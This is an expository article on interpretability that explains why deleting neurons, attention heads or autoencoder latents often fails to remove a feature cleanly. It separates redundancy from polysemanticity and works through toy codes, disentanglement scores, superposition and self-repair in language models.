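# Redundancy and Polysemanticity: Two Different Reasons Why Removing Units Fails to Remove a Feature

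## Units, features and what it means to remove a unit

A *unit* is any component of an artificial neural network that a person can delete whole, such as a neuron, a channel in an image network or an attention head in a language model. A *feature* is a property of the input, or a skill, that the network represents and uses, such as the fact that a text is in French or how to write Python. Engineers often delete units to remove a feature from a finished network, but this works cleanly only if few units carry the feature and those units carry little else. *Redundancy* means that more units carry a feature than the network needs in order to use it, so the feature can survive if some of those units remain. *Polysemanticity* means that one unit carries several unrelated features, so deleting it also damages other abilities. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases features and units don't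 match one to one.

### A layer as a space, a feature as a direction

A network computes in layers. For a given input, each neuron in a layer outputs a number, called its activation. The activations of n neurons form a vector h = (h₁, …, hₙ), a point in a space with one axis per neuron. "Neuron" is a loose term, and *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, also applies it to elements of the feature maps in image networks. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the neurons are in feed-forward blocks, which alternate with attention layers. The heads in the attention layers move information from one word position to another.

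Where in this space is a feature? The usual answer is that it is a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the state of a layer as a weighted sum, h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, in which dₖ is the direction that belongs to feature k and aₖ is how strongly the feature is present. How the network works out aₖ from the input may be as complicated as one likes; only the last step, from features to activations, is linear. A neuron is a *carrier* of feature k if dₖ has an appreciable entry on that neuron's axis. (How large is appreciable is a question for the next section.)

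This picture is a hypothesis with a good deal of support and some known exceptions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) cite Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles, which no single direction can capture. Bereska and Gavves also define a feature more strictly than people who try to remove features tend to, as something that can't be broken down into simpler independent factors. Coding ability would hardly meet that definition. A removal target that broad presumably consists of many directions, and the argument below applies to each of them.

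If features are directions, a single neuron is only one of infinitely many directions that could represent a feature. In some layers, there is no reason to study neurons individually because the axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input of a language model. If you multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and the next layer's weights by M⁻¹, the network computes exactly what it did before, although every axis now means something else.

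An activation function removes this freedom. ReLU, a common one, replaces each negative coordinate with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The rotation changes the result, so the neuron axes differ from all other axes. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a *privileged basis*. A privileged basis gives features some tendency to line up with neurons, and it makes it sensible to ask what a neuron represents. But neurons don't always match a single feature, and Elhage and colleagues write that those that do seem to be rare in large language models.

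### Removing units, step by step

Unit-level removal is the deletion or silencing of whole units in order to remove a feature. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, offer a plain version of the procedure. They start with two collections of text, one that exercises the unwanted skill (the forget set) and one that exercises everything they want to keep (the retain set). They run the model on both and give each neuron n a score:

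Score(n) = importance on the forget set ÷ (importance on the retain set + ε)

Importance here is usually the neuron's average absolute activation, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. They delete the highest-scoring 2 percent of the feed-forward neurons by setting their incoming and outgoing weights and their biases to zero. Then they test the model on both sets, rescore the remaining neurons and repeat. Rescoring matters because later components sometimes change their output to compensate for a deleted one, an effect known as self-repair.

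*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, 2026) scores each neuron by the difference between its average activation on the target task and on other tasks, divided by its standard deviation. The method then removes the chosen neurons' rows and columns from the weight matrices. Siam and colleagues acknowledge that this score measures a neuron's preference for the target task, not how much the task uses it. A neuron with average activations of 0.5 on the target task and 0.8 elsewhere has the same difference as one with 0.1 and 0.4, although it is five times as active on the target task. The score can therefore miss neurons that the target task shares with other tasks.

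Permanently deleting a unit is called *pruning*. *Ablation* is a broader term for running the network with a unit's output replaced by a value that carries no information about the input, and comparing performance with and without the replacement. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the unit's average over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the unit's activation on some other input. An activation can be split into a constant part, the average, and a part that varies from input to input. Zero ablation removes both, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) considers this an advantage of mean ablation because it keeps the network near its normal range, whereas zero is an arbitrary point that may lie far outside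 it. However, mean ablation doesn't remove a feature that is constant across the reference set. If every text in the set is French, for example, "French" belongs to the constant part and stays in place.

The damage measured after an ablation can have two sources, which Li and Janson (2024) separate in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Ablation deletes the information that a unit carried, and it may also feed false or incoherent information to the layers downstream, which they call spoofing. To keep spoofing small, they replace the unit's output with the constant that hurts performance least. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. For the median component, the best constant produced 11.1 percent of the loss that zero ablation produced, and 33.0 percent of the loss that mean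 ablation produced. So most of the harm measured when zero-ablating a typical component on that task came from the choice of zero as the replacement value. This matters for pruning, which permanently fixes a neuron's output at zero. An engineer can do less damage without adding computation by using a better constant, because the constant multiplied by the neuron's outgoing weights can be added to the next bias term.

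### Two ways to fail

After the deletion, the network may have *leftover ability*, meaning it can still do what it was supposed to forget. Suppose someone wants a language model to lose one fact, the answer to "The capital of Tanzania is ___". In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) illustrate how that can go wrong with a schematic case of ten neurons that hold a fact. The probability of the right answer hardly changes if neurons 1 and 2 are silenced, or if 3, 4 and 5 are silenced, but it collapses if all five are. In their experiments, they searched for the smallest version of this, pairs of neurons that are harmless to silence singly but harmful to silence together. They found such pairs in multilingual and single-language versions of BERT and GPT, two older families of language model. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through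 Attention Head Intervention*, note the same problem with attention heads. If two components do the same job, a test that removes one at a time will make both look unimportant.

The deletion may also cause *collateral damage*, meaning harm to features it was meant to spare. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. Deleting this neuron to make the model worse at Korean would probably make it worse at citations too. This is an inference from what the neuron responds to, and a response does not prove that later layers use it.

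In the following sections, we argue that redundancy chiefly produces leftover ability and polysemanticity chiefly produces collateral damage. A three-unit example illustrates why. French text produces the activations (1, 1, 0) and a legal citation produces (0, 1, 1), so unit 2 carries both features. A later component detects French when h₁ + h₂ − h₃ is above 0.5, and another detects a citation when h₂ + h₃ is above 1.5.

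| Units silenced | French score on French text (needs more than 0.5) | Citation score on a citation (needs more than 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Unit 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 |

Silencing unit 1 alone does not remove French, because unit 2 is enough to carry it. Silencing unit 2 alone also leaves French intact, and it removes citations. Silencing both units removes both French and citations. The two failures, French surviving and citations being lost, can each occur without the other. If citations had their own unit, deleting units 1 and 2 would remove French without affecting citations, however redundant French was. If only unit 2 carried French, deleting it would remove French completely but still destroy citations.

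Both failures have other causes too, hence the word "chiefly". The target feature can survive because a poor score misses a unit that carries it, or because self-repair restores an ability that the deletion did interrupt. Other features can be damaged through spoofing, even if the deleted unit never carried them, or because some skills overlap in substance. Pochinkov and Schoots found it harder to remove Python while keeping other programming languages than to remove code while keeping general text, which is what one would expect if Python and Java draw on much the same knowledge. Reducing one failure can also worsen the other, because sparing mixed units to limit the damage leaves some carriers of the target feature in place. In OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, cutting coding performance by about 80 percent also cut performance on general text by 20 percent. When performance on general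 text fell by only 5 percent, coding performance fell by only about 35 percent.

Evidence on how serious this problem is in practice is uneven. Siam and colleagues removed roughly the 10 percent of feed-forward neurons most selective for mathematics or for code from models specialised in those tasks. Accuracy on the task fell to almost nothing, while answers to general questions and everyday dialogue stayed fairly close to those of the intact model. However, they deliberately did not test the mathematics models on code or the code models on mathematics, on the ground that the two skills share structure, so they did not measure the abilities most exposed to collateral damage. In *Forget-It-All* (2026), a study of image generators, pruning the attention projections either badly damaged the pictures or failed to remove the unwanted concepts fully; pruning one particular feed-forward projection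 worked best. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) reports that ablating individual weights worked far better than ablating neurons, which it describes as "not granular enough". Neurons that mix features would explain that result, since a neuron's individual connections may be more specific to one feature than the neuron as a whole.

The distinction matters for different reasons in unlearning, pruning and ablation research. In unlearning, which tries to make a model lose dangerous or private knowledge, leftover ability is the more serious failure because it can go unnoticed. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) finds that unlearning methods tend to create neurons that suppress the display of the knowledge while leaving the neurons that hold it intact. Redundancy helps those who prune models to make them cheaper to run. When Siam and colleagues deleted the least task-selective 10 percent of neurons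 from a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, its accuracy fell from 94.5 to 92.2 percent. Researchers who test explanations by ablation find redundancy harder to deal with, because a small effect may mean that a unit does not matter or that another unit does the same work. Räuker and colleagues point out that the effect of disturbing one neuron can depend on which others are disturbed at the same time.

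### Dropout, sparsity penalties and sparse autoencoders

How a network was trained partly determines how many units carry a feature and how many features a unit carries. Two training techniques and one analysis tool come up repeatedly below.

*Dropout* switches off a new random set of units at each training step. It multiplies each activation by zero with probability p and by 1/(1 − p) otherwise. After training, all units stay on. Pochinkov and Schoots list a dropout rate of 0.1 for OPT and none for Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI.

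A *sparsity penalty* is a term added to the training loss that pushes some quantity to zero. An L1 penalty on activations adds λ(|h₁| + … + |hₙ|), averaged over inputs, where λ sets the strength; it favours networks in which few units are active on any one input. An L1 penalty on weights adds the absolute values of the connection strengths and favours networks with few connections. A group penalty collects weights into groups, such as all the weights that belong to one neuron, and adds up the lengths of the groups, where a group's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This pushes all the weights in a group to zero together, and a neuron whose weights are all zero is effectively deleted. An activation penalty only pushes units to be silent on most inputs, so the units can remain in the network.

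A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate small network that researchers usually train on the activations of a finished one. Bricken and colleagues built theirs to reconstruct the activation vector h as a constant plus a sum of terms fᵢ(h)dᵢ, where each dᵢ is a learned direction and each fᵢ(h) is the activation of a *latent*, which is zero or positive. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the latents, so that only a few are active at once. There are usually more latents than neurons. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 131,072 latents, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely. A latent counts as a unit here because we can delete it whole by subtracting its term from h. But its direction usually runs across many neurons, so deleting it is unit-level removal in the autoencoder and *direction-level removal* in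 the underlying network, which means erasing one direction in a layer's activation space without deleting any neuron.

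## Counting carriers per feature and features per unit

A table with a row for each feature in a layer and a column for each unit can show both redundancy and polysemanticity. Each cell holds the entry of the feature's direction on that unit's axis. A feature is redundant when its row has several nonzero cells, one for each unit that carries it, and a unit is polysemantic when its column has several, one for each feature it carries. Either can occur without the other. For example, a row can have many nonzero cells even if every column has only one.

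### Two features in four units

Suppose a layer has four units and represents two features, A and B. A *code* assigns each feature a direction, d_A for A and d_B for B. If a and b are the strengths of A and B in a given input, the state of the layer is h = a·d_A + b·d_B. Four codes are enough to cover every combination of redundant or not and polysemantic or not.

| Code | Direction of A | Direction of B | Carriers per feature | Carriers needed to read it | Features per unit in use |
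|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copied | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | (½, ½, ½, ½) | (½, −½, ½, −½) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Shared | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

All the directions have length 1 (0.71 is 1/√2). In the copied code, units 1 and 2 both equal 0.71a, and either is enough to recover a. In the mixed code, units 1 and 3 equal ½(a + b) and units 2 and 4 equal ½(a − b). No single unit is enough to recover a, since a high value of unit 1 could come from either feature. Units 1 and 2 together are enough to recover both features, because h₁ + h₂ = a and h₁ − h₂ = b. Units 3 and 4 repeat units 1 and 2.

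The shared code puts both features on unit 1 with opposite signs, so h₁ = a − b. Unit 1 has to be able to go negative, so it can't be a ReLU neuron. If a and b are never negative and only one feature is present, ReLU(h₁) gives a and ReLU(−h₁) gives b. If both are present at equal strength, they cancel and the readout misses both. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the resulting loss for features that are either on or off, each on with probability p independently of the other. The ReLU readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 95 percent if each feature occurs in one input out of twenty. The best linear readout explains 50 percent, however rare the features are.

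Suppose the mixed code is cut down to two units, with A at (0.71, 0.71) and B at (0.71, −0.71). Each feature still has two carriers, but a readout now needs both to tell A from B, so the features are spread out without being redundant. Whether a unit is needed also depends on the accuracy required. In the copied code, if every unit has independent noise of the same size, averaging the two copies halves the error variance compared with reading one. The second copy is therefore surplus only if the rest of the network can work with the less precise estimate of a.

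### Completeness and disentanglement

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) introduces two scores that summarise such a table. They were designed for research on training networks in which each unit represents one factor of the data, such as an object's colour or the camera angle. Both scores are calculated from Rₖᵢ, the importance of unit i to feature k. For the four codes, we can use the squared entry of the direction as Rₖᵢ. Let n be the number of features and m the number of units.

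*Completeness* looks along a row. Divide each importance by the row's total to get shares pₖᵢ, then compute

Cₖ = 1 + Σᵢ pₖᵢ log_m pₖᵢ

*Disentanglement* looks down a column. Divide each importance by the column's total to get shares qₖᵢ, then compute

Dᵢ = 1 + Σₖ qₖᵢ log_n qₖᵢ

Both are one minus an entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread, and a share of zero contributes nothing. A feature with a single carrier has completeness 1, and a feature spread evenly over all m units has completeness 0. A unit with one feature has disentanglement 1, and a unit that matters equally to all n features has 0. To get one figure for a layer, Eastwood and Williams average completeness over features and disentanglement over units, weighting each unit by its share of the total importance. Idle units therefore drop out. (In their paper the units are the rows and the features the columns.)

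In the copied code, feature A has shares ½, ½, 0, 0. The logarithm of ½ to base 4 is −½, so completeness is 1 − ½ = ½. In the mixed code, all four shares are ¼, whose logarithm to base 4 is −1, so completeness is 0. In both the mixed code and the shared code, unit 1 divides its importance equally between A and B, so its disentanglement is 0.

| Code | Redundant | Polysemantic | Completeness | Disentanglement of the units in use |
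|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | no | no | 1 | 1 |
| Copied | yes | no | ½ | 1 |
| Mixed | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Shared | no | yes | 1 | 0 |

According to *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020), measures built on a table of features and units typically reduce each row or column to the gap between its two largest entries. Along the rows, that gap is zero for both the copied code and the mixed code, so it can't distinguish two carriers from four.

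The definition of a carrier leaves open how large an entry must be to count. Hardly any entry in a trained network is exactly zero, and any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Completeness gives an effective number of carriers, m^(1−C), that needs no cutoff. It equals 1, 2, 4 and 1 for the four codes. A direction with entries 0.99, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 has about 1.1 effective carriers, although three of its entries are nonzero. The matching number of features in a unit is n^(1−D). These numbers are safer to compare between layers than the scores, because the scores depend on the base of the logarithm. For example, two equal carriers give a completeness of ½ in a layer of four units and 0.89 in a layer of 512.

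Low completeness does not by itself mean redundancy. The cut-down mixed code, placed in a layer of four units, has the same completeness as the copied code, although only the copied code has a spare carrier. Eastwood and Williams also found low completeness without redundancy. They generated pictures of a teapot with varying angles and colours, and trained several models to compress each picture into ten numbers. Principal component analysis, the simplest of the methods, spread the teapot's horizontal angle over many of the ten, and each of them held distinct information about it. Even the best model used three numbers for the angle, which runs in a circle and so can't be represented by a single number without a break.

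Features can be easy to recover even when the score is low. A linear readout recovers A and B perfectly from the mixed code, which scores 0 on both measures. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) give linear mixing as their example of a representation with perfect recovery and the worst possible disentanglement, and they add a separate score for how simple a readout can be and still recover the features.

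The importances in a trained network also have to be estimated. Eastwood and Williams did this by training a predictor of each feature from the units and checking which units it relied on. The results depend on the predictor. For principal component analysis, disentanglement was 0.29 with a lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty on its weights, and 0.50 with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A lasso is particularly poor at finding exact copies. To recover a from the copied code, it can put a weight of 1.41 on either unit 1 or unit 2 alone, or 0.71 on each. The prediction and the penalty are the same each way, so the completeness of A might come out as 1 or as ½. Testing for redundancy requires refitting the predictor on subsets of the units to see how few are enough.

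Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, provide evidence that the two scores can differ sharply in language models. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and computed both scores for the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Disentanglement was high and completeness low for every type of autoencoder. Most latents responded to one of the four concepts, but each concept was spread over many latents. The latents for a concept look more like fragments, each covering some of the cases in which the concept applies, than like the copies in a copied code. A predictor's accuracy typically levelled off only once it used about ten of them, whereas one would have been enough if they were plain copies.

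Even with high disentanglement, a latent could affect more than one concept. Mueller and colleagues set the latent most correlated with a concept to five times its highest activation and measured the shift in all the concepts at the model's last layer. With a standard autoencoder on Pythia-70M, and concepts that were almost uncorrelated in the training sentences, the target shifted on average only 0.29 times as much as all the values of the other concepts combined. Since there are seven to nine of those values, the target still shifted roughly twice as much as a typical one. Some of this spillover may come from pushing the latent so far outside its normal range. Even so, the concepts a unit predicts can differ considerably from the concepts it affects, and anyone choosing units to delete needs to know which concepts each unit affects.

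### Why enough copying forces sharing

Let the n features have r carriers each on average, and let the m units have s features each on average. Counting the filled cells row by row gives n·r. Counting the same cells column by column gives m·s. Therefore

n·r = m·s

and s = r·n/m. If r is greater than m/n, then s is greater than 1 and at least one unit carries two features or more. A layer of 512 units and 100 features has room for five carriers per feature with no sharing at all. At six carriers each, there would be 600 links for 512 units, and some units would have to double up.

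In the running example, the limit m/n is 2. The mixed code has r = 4, so any other arrangement with four carriers per feature would also have shared units. The copied code is exactly at the limit. It uses every unit once, so a third copy of either feature would have to share a unit. Below the limit, the count doesn't determine whether units are shared. The one-to-one code and the shared code both have r = 1 and s = ½, but the one-to-one code uses two units for one feature each, while the shared code puts both features on one unit and leaves three idle. A method that reduces the number of carriers per feature therefore makes polysemanticity avoidable, but doesn't by itself remove it.

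If features outnumber units, m/n is below 1 and the features cannot each have even one exclusive carrier. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes this point with the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two. Spreading each feature over several units multiplies the sharing. Suppose that the 4,096 latents that Bricken and colleagues studied in a layer of 512 neurons were all real features of that layer. With one carrier per feature, the average neuron would carry eight features. With fifty carriers per feature, a modest number for a direction in a 512-dimensional space, it would carry 400.

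The identity also implies that if a layer has more units than features and every unit carries at least one feature, some features must have more than one carrier. It needs a yes-or-no rule for which cells count as filled, and the effective numbers above satisfy it only approximately. It also doesn't distinguish related features from unrelated ones, so a unit with two links might carry "French" and "French poetry", and few people would call that unit polysemantic.

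### Polysemanticity is not superposition

Polysemanticity is a property of a unit, whereas *superposition* is a property of a layer and its feature directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) says that a layer of dimension n in superposition "may linearly represent many more than n features". More than n directions can't all be at right angles in n dimensions, so some of them overlap (their dot product isn't zero).

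Shi and colleagues use a definition based on overlap, which they take from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). A set of features is in superposition if each direction overlaps with at least one other in the set and a single readout can recover every feature to a chosen accuracy. This definition usually agrees with the one based on counting, but they disagree on the shared code. A and B are in superposition by the overlap definition, and their directions have a dot product of −1, as large an overlap as unit vectors can have. By the count, they are in superposition only within unit 1, where two features occupy one dimension, because the layer as a whole has four dimensions for two features.

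Overlap always produces shared units. A dot product is a sum over units of one entry times the other, and it can only differ from zero if both entries do on some unit. That unit carries both features. But the converse is false, as the mixed code demonstrates: every unit in it carries A and B, and the dot product is ¼ − ¼ + ¼ − ¼ = 0. The directions are at right angles and merely lie askew to the neuron axes. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, draw the same contrast between rotated and non-orthogonal directions, both of which give polysemantic neurons. They also offer a measure that responds only to overlap. The *capacity* of feature k is

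(dₖ·dₖ)² ÷ Σⱼ (dₖ·dⱼ)²

where the sum includes k itself. It can be understood as the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. It equals 1 for both features in the one-to-one, copied and mixed codes, and ½ in the shared code. Rotating all the directions together leaves it unchanged, whereas completeness and disentanglement can go from 1 to 0.

This difference matters for removal because erasing A's direction leaves B intact in the mixed code but destroys it in the shared one. An engineer who finds a neuron with unrelated features can't tell from that alone which case applies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns against inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons and cites work in which such neurons arose even though features did not outnumber neurons.

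The vocabulary of older work can mislead here. Cognitive scientists have long used the term "distributed representations", and according to the abstract of the thesis *Distributed Representation*, the essence of distribution is "semantic superposition", in which several contents are represented together. The mixed code would presumably count as superposed in that sense. The word "distributed" is also easily applied both to a feature with many carriers and to the activity of a unit that serves many features, which again confuses the row with the column.

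### Without a list of true features

All these counts require a known list of features. Eastwood and Williams could fill in their table because they had generated the teapot pictures and chosen the factors themselves. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and Scherlis and colleagues concede that "feature" is a "somewhat fuzzy concept". *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* gives an example in which colour has two dimensions, one per unit, with red at (1, 0), blue at (0, 1) and their combination, purple, at (1, 1). Both units are monosemantic if the list contains only red and blue, but each carries two features if the list also contains purple.

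This objection is more damaging to polysemanticity than to redundancy. Counting the carriers of French requires a definition of French and access to the units, both of which are available, and adding other features to the list doesn't change the count. Calling a unit monosemantic, however, is a claim about every feature, including those nobody thought to list. Under a fixed rule for filling cells, a longer list can add features to a unit's column but never remove them. Mueller and colleagues measured high disentanglement relative to four concepts, so a latent for past tense that also responded to HTTP requests would have received a perfect score. Looking at what activates a unit most strongly is not a dependable way to complete the list. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the top examples for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those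 for trained neurons.

Redundancy can be estimated for a whole layer without any list. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, infer it from the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how the units vary together. Its eigenvalues measure the variation along perpendicular directions, so the number of non-zero eigenvalues is the number of dimensions the activity fills. If A and B vary independently and equally, the one-to-one code has two active units and two non-zero eigenvalues. The copied and mixed codes have four active units and two non-zero eigenvalues, and the shared code has one active unit and one non-zero eigenvalue. The number of active units per dimension is therefore 1, 2, 2 and 1, the same as the ratio of carriers to carriers needed in each code. In a real network, noise makes all the eigenvalues positive,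 so one has to judge which are small enough to ignore.

The covariance does not show that the mixed code is polysemantic and the copied one is not. Whether the activations can show this depends on how the features are distributed. Suppose a and b are independent and follow the same bell curve. Then a pair of units holding (a, b) and a pair holding (0.71(a + b), 0.71(a − b)) have the same joint distribution, so no analysis of the activations can identify the mixed pair. Eastwood and Williams accept that their scores lose their meaning in such cases. If the features are sparse, so that each is usually absent, a plot of one unit against the other shows points along the axes for the monosemantic pair and along the diagonals for the mixed pair. Sparse autoencoders rely on this kind of structure. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use the autoencoders'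 latents to estimate an effective number of features, although the latents are themselves estimates of the features.

An engineer who wants to remove one feature needs only the target's row of the table, which shows which units to consider, and the columns for those units. The important entries in those columns are the abilities the model has to keep, and the retain set is an attempt to list them. A feature missing from both the forget set and the retain set can disappear along with the target without any test detecting the loss.

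## One feature in many units: copies, shares and backups

Knowing how many units carry a feature isn't enough to predict the effect of deleting one, because three arrangements can all look like redundancy. The units may be *copies*, any one of which is enough for the later layers. They may be *shares*, each of which adds part of the signal. Or one unit may carry the feature while others are *backups*, which stay inactive until that unit is removed. Shares are redundant only if the network can manage with less than the full signal.

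### How ability falls as the carriers go

In the copied code, units 1 and 2 both equal 0.71a, where a is the strength of feature A. A *reader*, meaning any later component that uses the feature, can recover a by computing 0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂. Deleting unit 1 reduces this sum to ½a. If the reader responds in proportion to the sum, its response also halves, so the two units act as shares of the feature. If instead the reader switches on above 0.3, and a is 1 whenever the feature is present, the remaining 0.5 is still enough to switch it on. The deletion then has no effect, so the same two units act as copies.

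The curves are easier to tell apart with four carriers. In the table below, each copy or share supplies a quarter of the signal, and the reader of the copies switches on above 0.2. In the backup arrangement, only one of the four units is active at a time. Deleting it activates the next, which provides 70 percent of its predecessor's ability.

| Ability left after deleting | 0 units | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units | 4 units |
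|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shares | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Backups, active unit first | 1 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Backups, silent units first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Deleting copies produces the same curve as deleting backups in the silent-first order, but the units behave differently before any deletion. All four copies are active when the feature is present, so an engineer can find them with a score based on activity, like the one Pochinkov and Schoots use. The same score won't identify silent backups until the engineer deletes the main carrier and scores the remaining units again.

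Units can also share a feature by each covering some of the cases in which it applies, as the latents that Mueller and colleagues studied seem to do. Deleting such units one by one lowers the model's average performance on the feature gradually, but on any one sentence the model may lose the ability completely or not at all. If an engineer deletes nine of ten such units and measures a 90 percent decline, the model may still handle the tenth kind of sentence as well as before.

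A measure that records only whether a model's answer changes can make shares of a feature look like copies. To detect questions outside a specialised medical model's field, *Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) measures the model's "dropout tolerance", the smallest fraction of a layer's neurons whose removal changes its answer. A tolerance of 30 percent fits copies, but it fits shares equally well, since the answer's probability may have been falling from the first neuron removed. Recording that probability as well as the answer would tell the two apart.

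### Prunable units and redundant units

A unit can be unnecessary because the network doesn't use it or because other units hold the same information. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix et al., 2019) defines a unit as *prunable* if the network's output stays nearly the same without it, and as *redundant* if its activity is a linear combination of the activities of other units in its layer. A redundant unit may still strongly affect the output.

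Casper and colleagues prove that units can be prunable without being redundant, and redundant without being prunable, by building networks that compute exactly the same function. If the last hidden layer has activity u and outgoing weights θ, the output is θu. The layer can be doubled without changing this output by adding units whose outgoing weights are zero. If the new units repeat u, they are both prunable and redundant. If their activity is unrelated to u, they are prunable but not redundant.

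The third network repeats u but gives the two halves the weights ½(θ + b) and ½(θ − b), where b is large. With θ = 1 and b = 10, the weights are 5.5 and −4.5, which still add up to 1. Deleting a unit from the second half changes the pair's contribution from u to 5.5u, and deleting its twin instead changes it to −4.5u. The network therefore needs both units, even though their activity is identical.

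In this case, deleting one twin ruins the output, so the removal looks successful, but the other twin still holds all the information about the feature. Changing one outgoing weight from 5.5 to 1 would restore the ability. By contrast, a prunable unit that is not redundant may respond strongly to the target feature even though no later layer uses its response, so deleting it removes nothing that the network was using.

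Prunable units and redundant units both become more common in wider networks. Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers and small networks at widths from a quarter to four times the standard size. They measured prunability by deleting random units until 20 percent of the predicted labels changed, and redundancy by counting how many dimensions of a layer's activity they could drop while losing 5 percent of its variance. In all but two of their comparisons, doubling the width more than doubled the number of such units. In one image network, AlexNet, changing only the variance of the initial weights increased one kind and reduced the other. They also distinguish individual from joint prunability, because each of two copies is prunable alone but the two are not prunable together.

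### Backups and other kinds of self-repair

Evidence for backups comes mostly from language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, the *residual stream*, from which the model calculates a score called a *logit* for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A component's *direct effect* is the part of a logit that comes straight from its output. Its *total effect* is the change in the logit when someone ablates the component and lets all later layers recompute. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since the ablation also removes an input to later layers.

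McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the reverse for most prompts and layers. They gave a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and applied resample ablation to one layer at a time. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often raised its own contribution to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70 percent of the drop in that logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 1 would show a total effect of about 0.3. Google DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout.

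A toy equation from the same study shows that the two responses have different consequences for removal. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is the ablated component's contribution, normally equal to u, and f is a later component's. If the later component is a backup, f is 0 while x is in place and becomes u when x is missing, so y equals u either way. If the later component erases, f is always −x, so y equals 0 either way. Ablating x leaves y unchanged in both cases, but a backup still carries the feature to the output by another route, whereas under erasure x made no net contribution even before ablation, and there may be no second carrier to look for.

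Partial erasure can look like a backup. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give the example of a component that adds x to a logit and a later component that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Zero-ablating the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Compared with the first component's direct effect, which is x, this looks like 0.7x of self-repair, although no other component has taken over its role.

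Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation lowers a head's direct effect by 0.5 but the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose after the ablation.

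Some of this repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before it calculates the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

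Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 percent rescaling alone hides more than half of the loss, with no compensation from other heads or neurons. Across many layers, rescaling offset about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though this figure is only a rough estimate. How often S falls depends on the type of ablation. On the 2 percent of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its highest direct effect, S fell on 91 percent of those tokens with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation.

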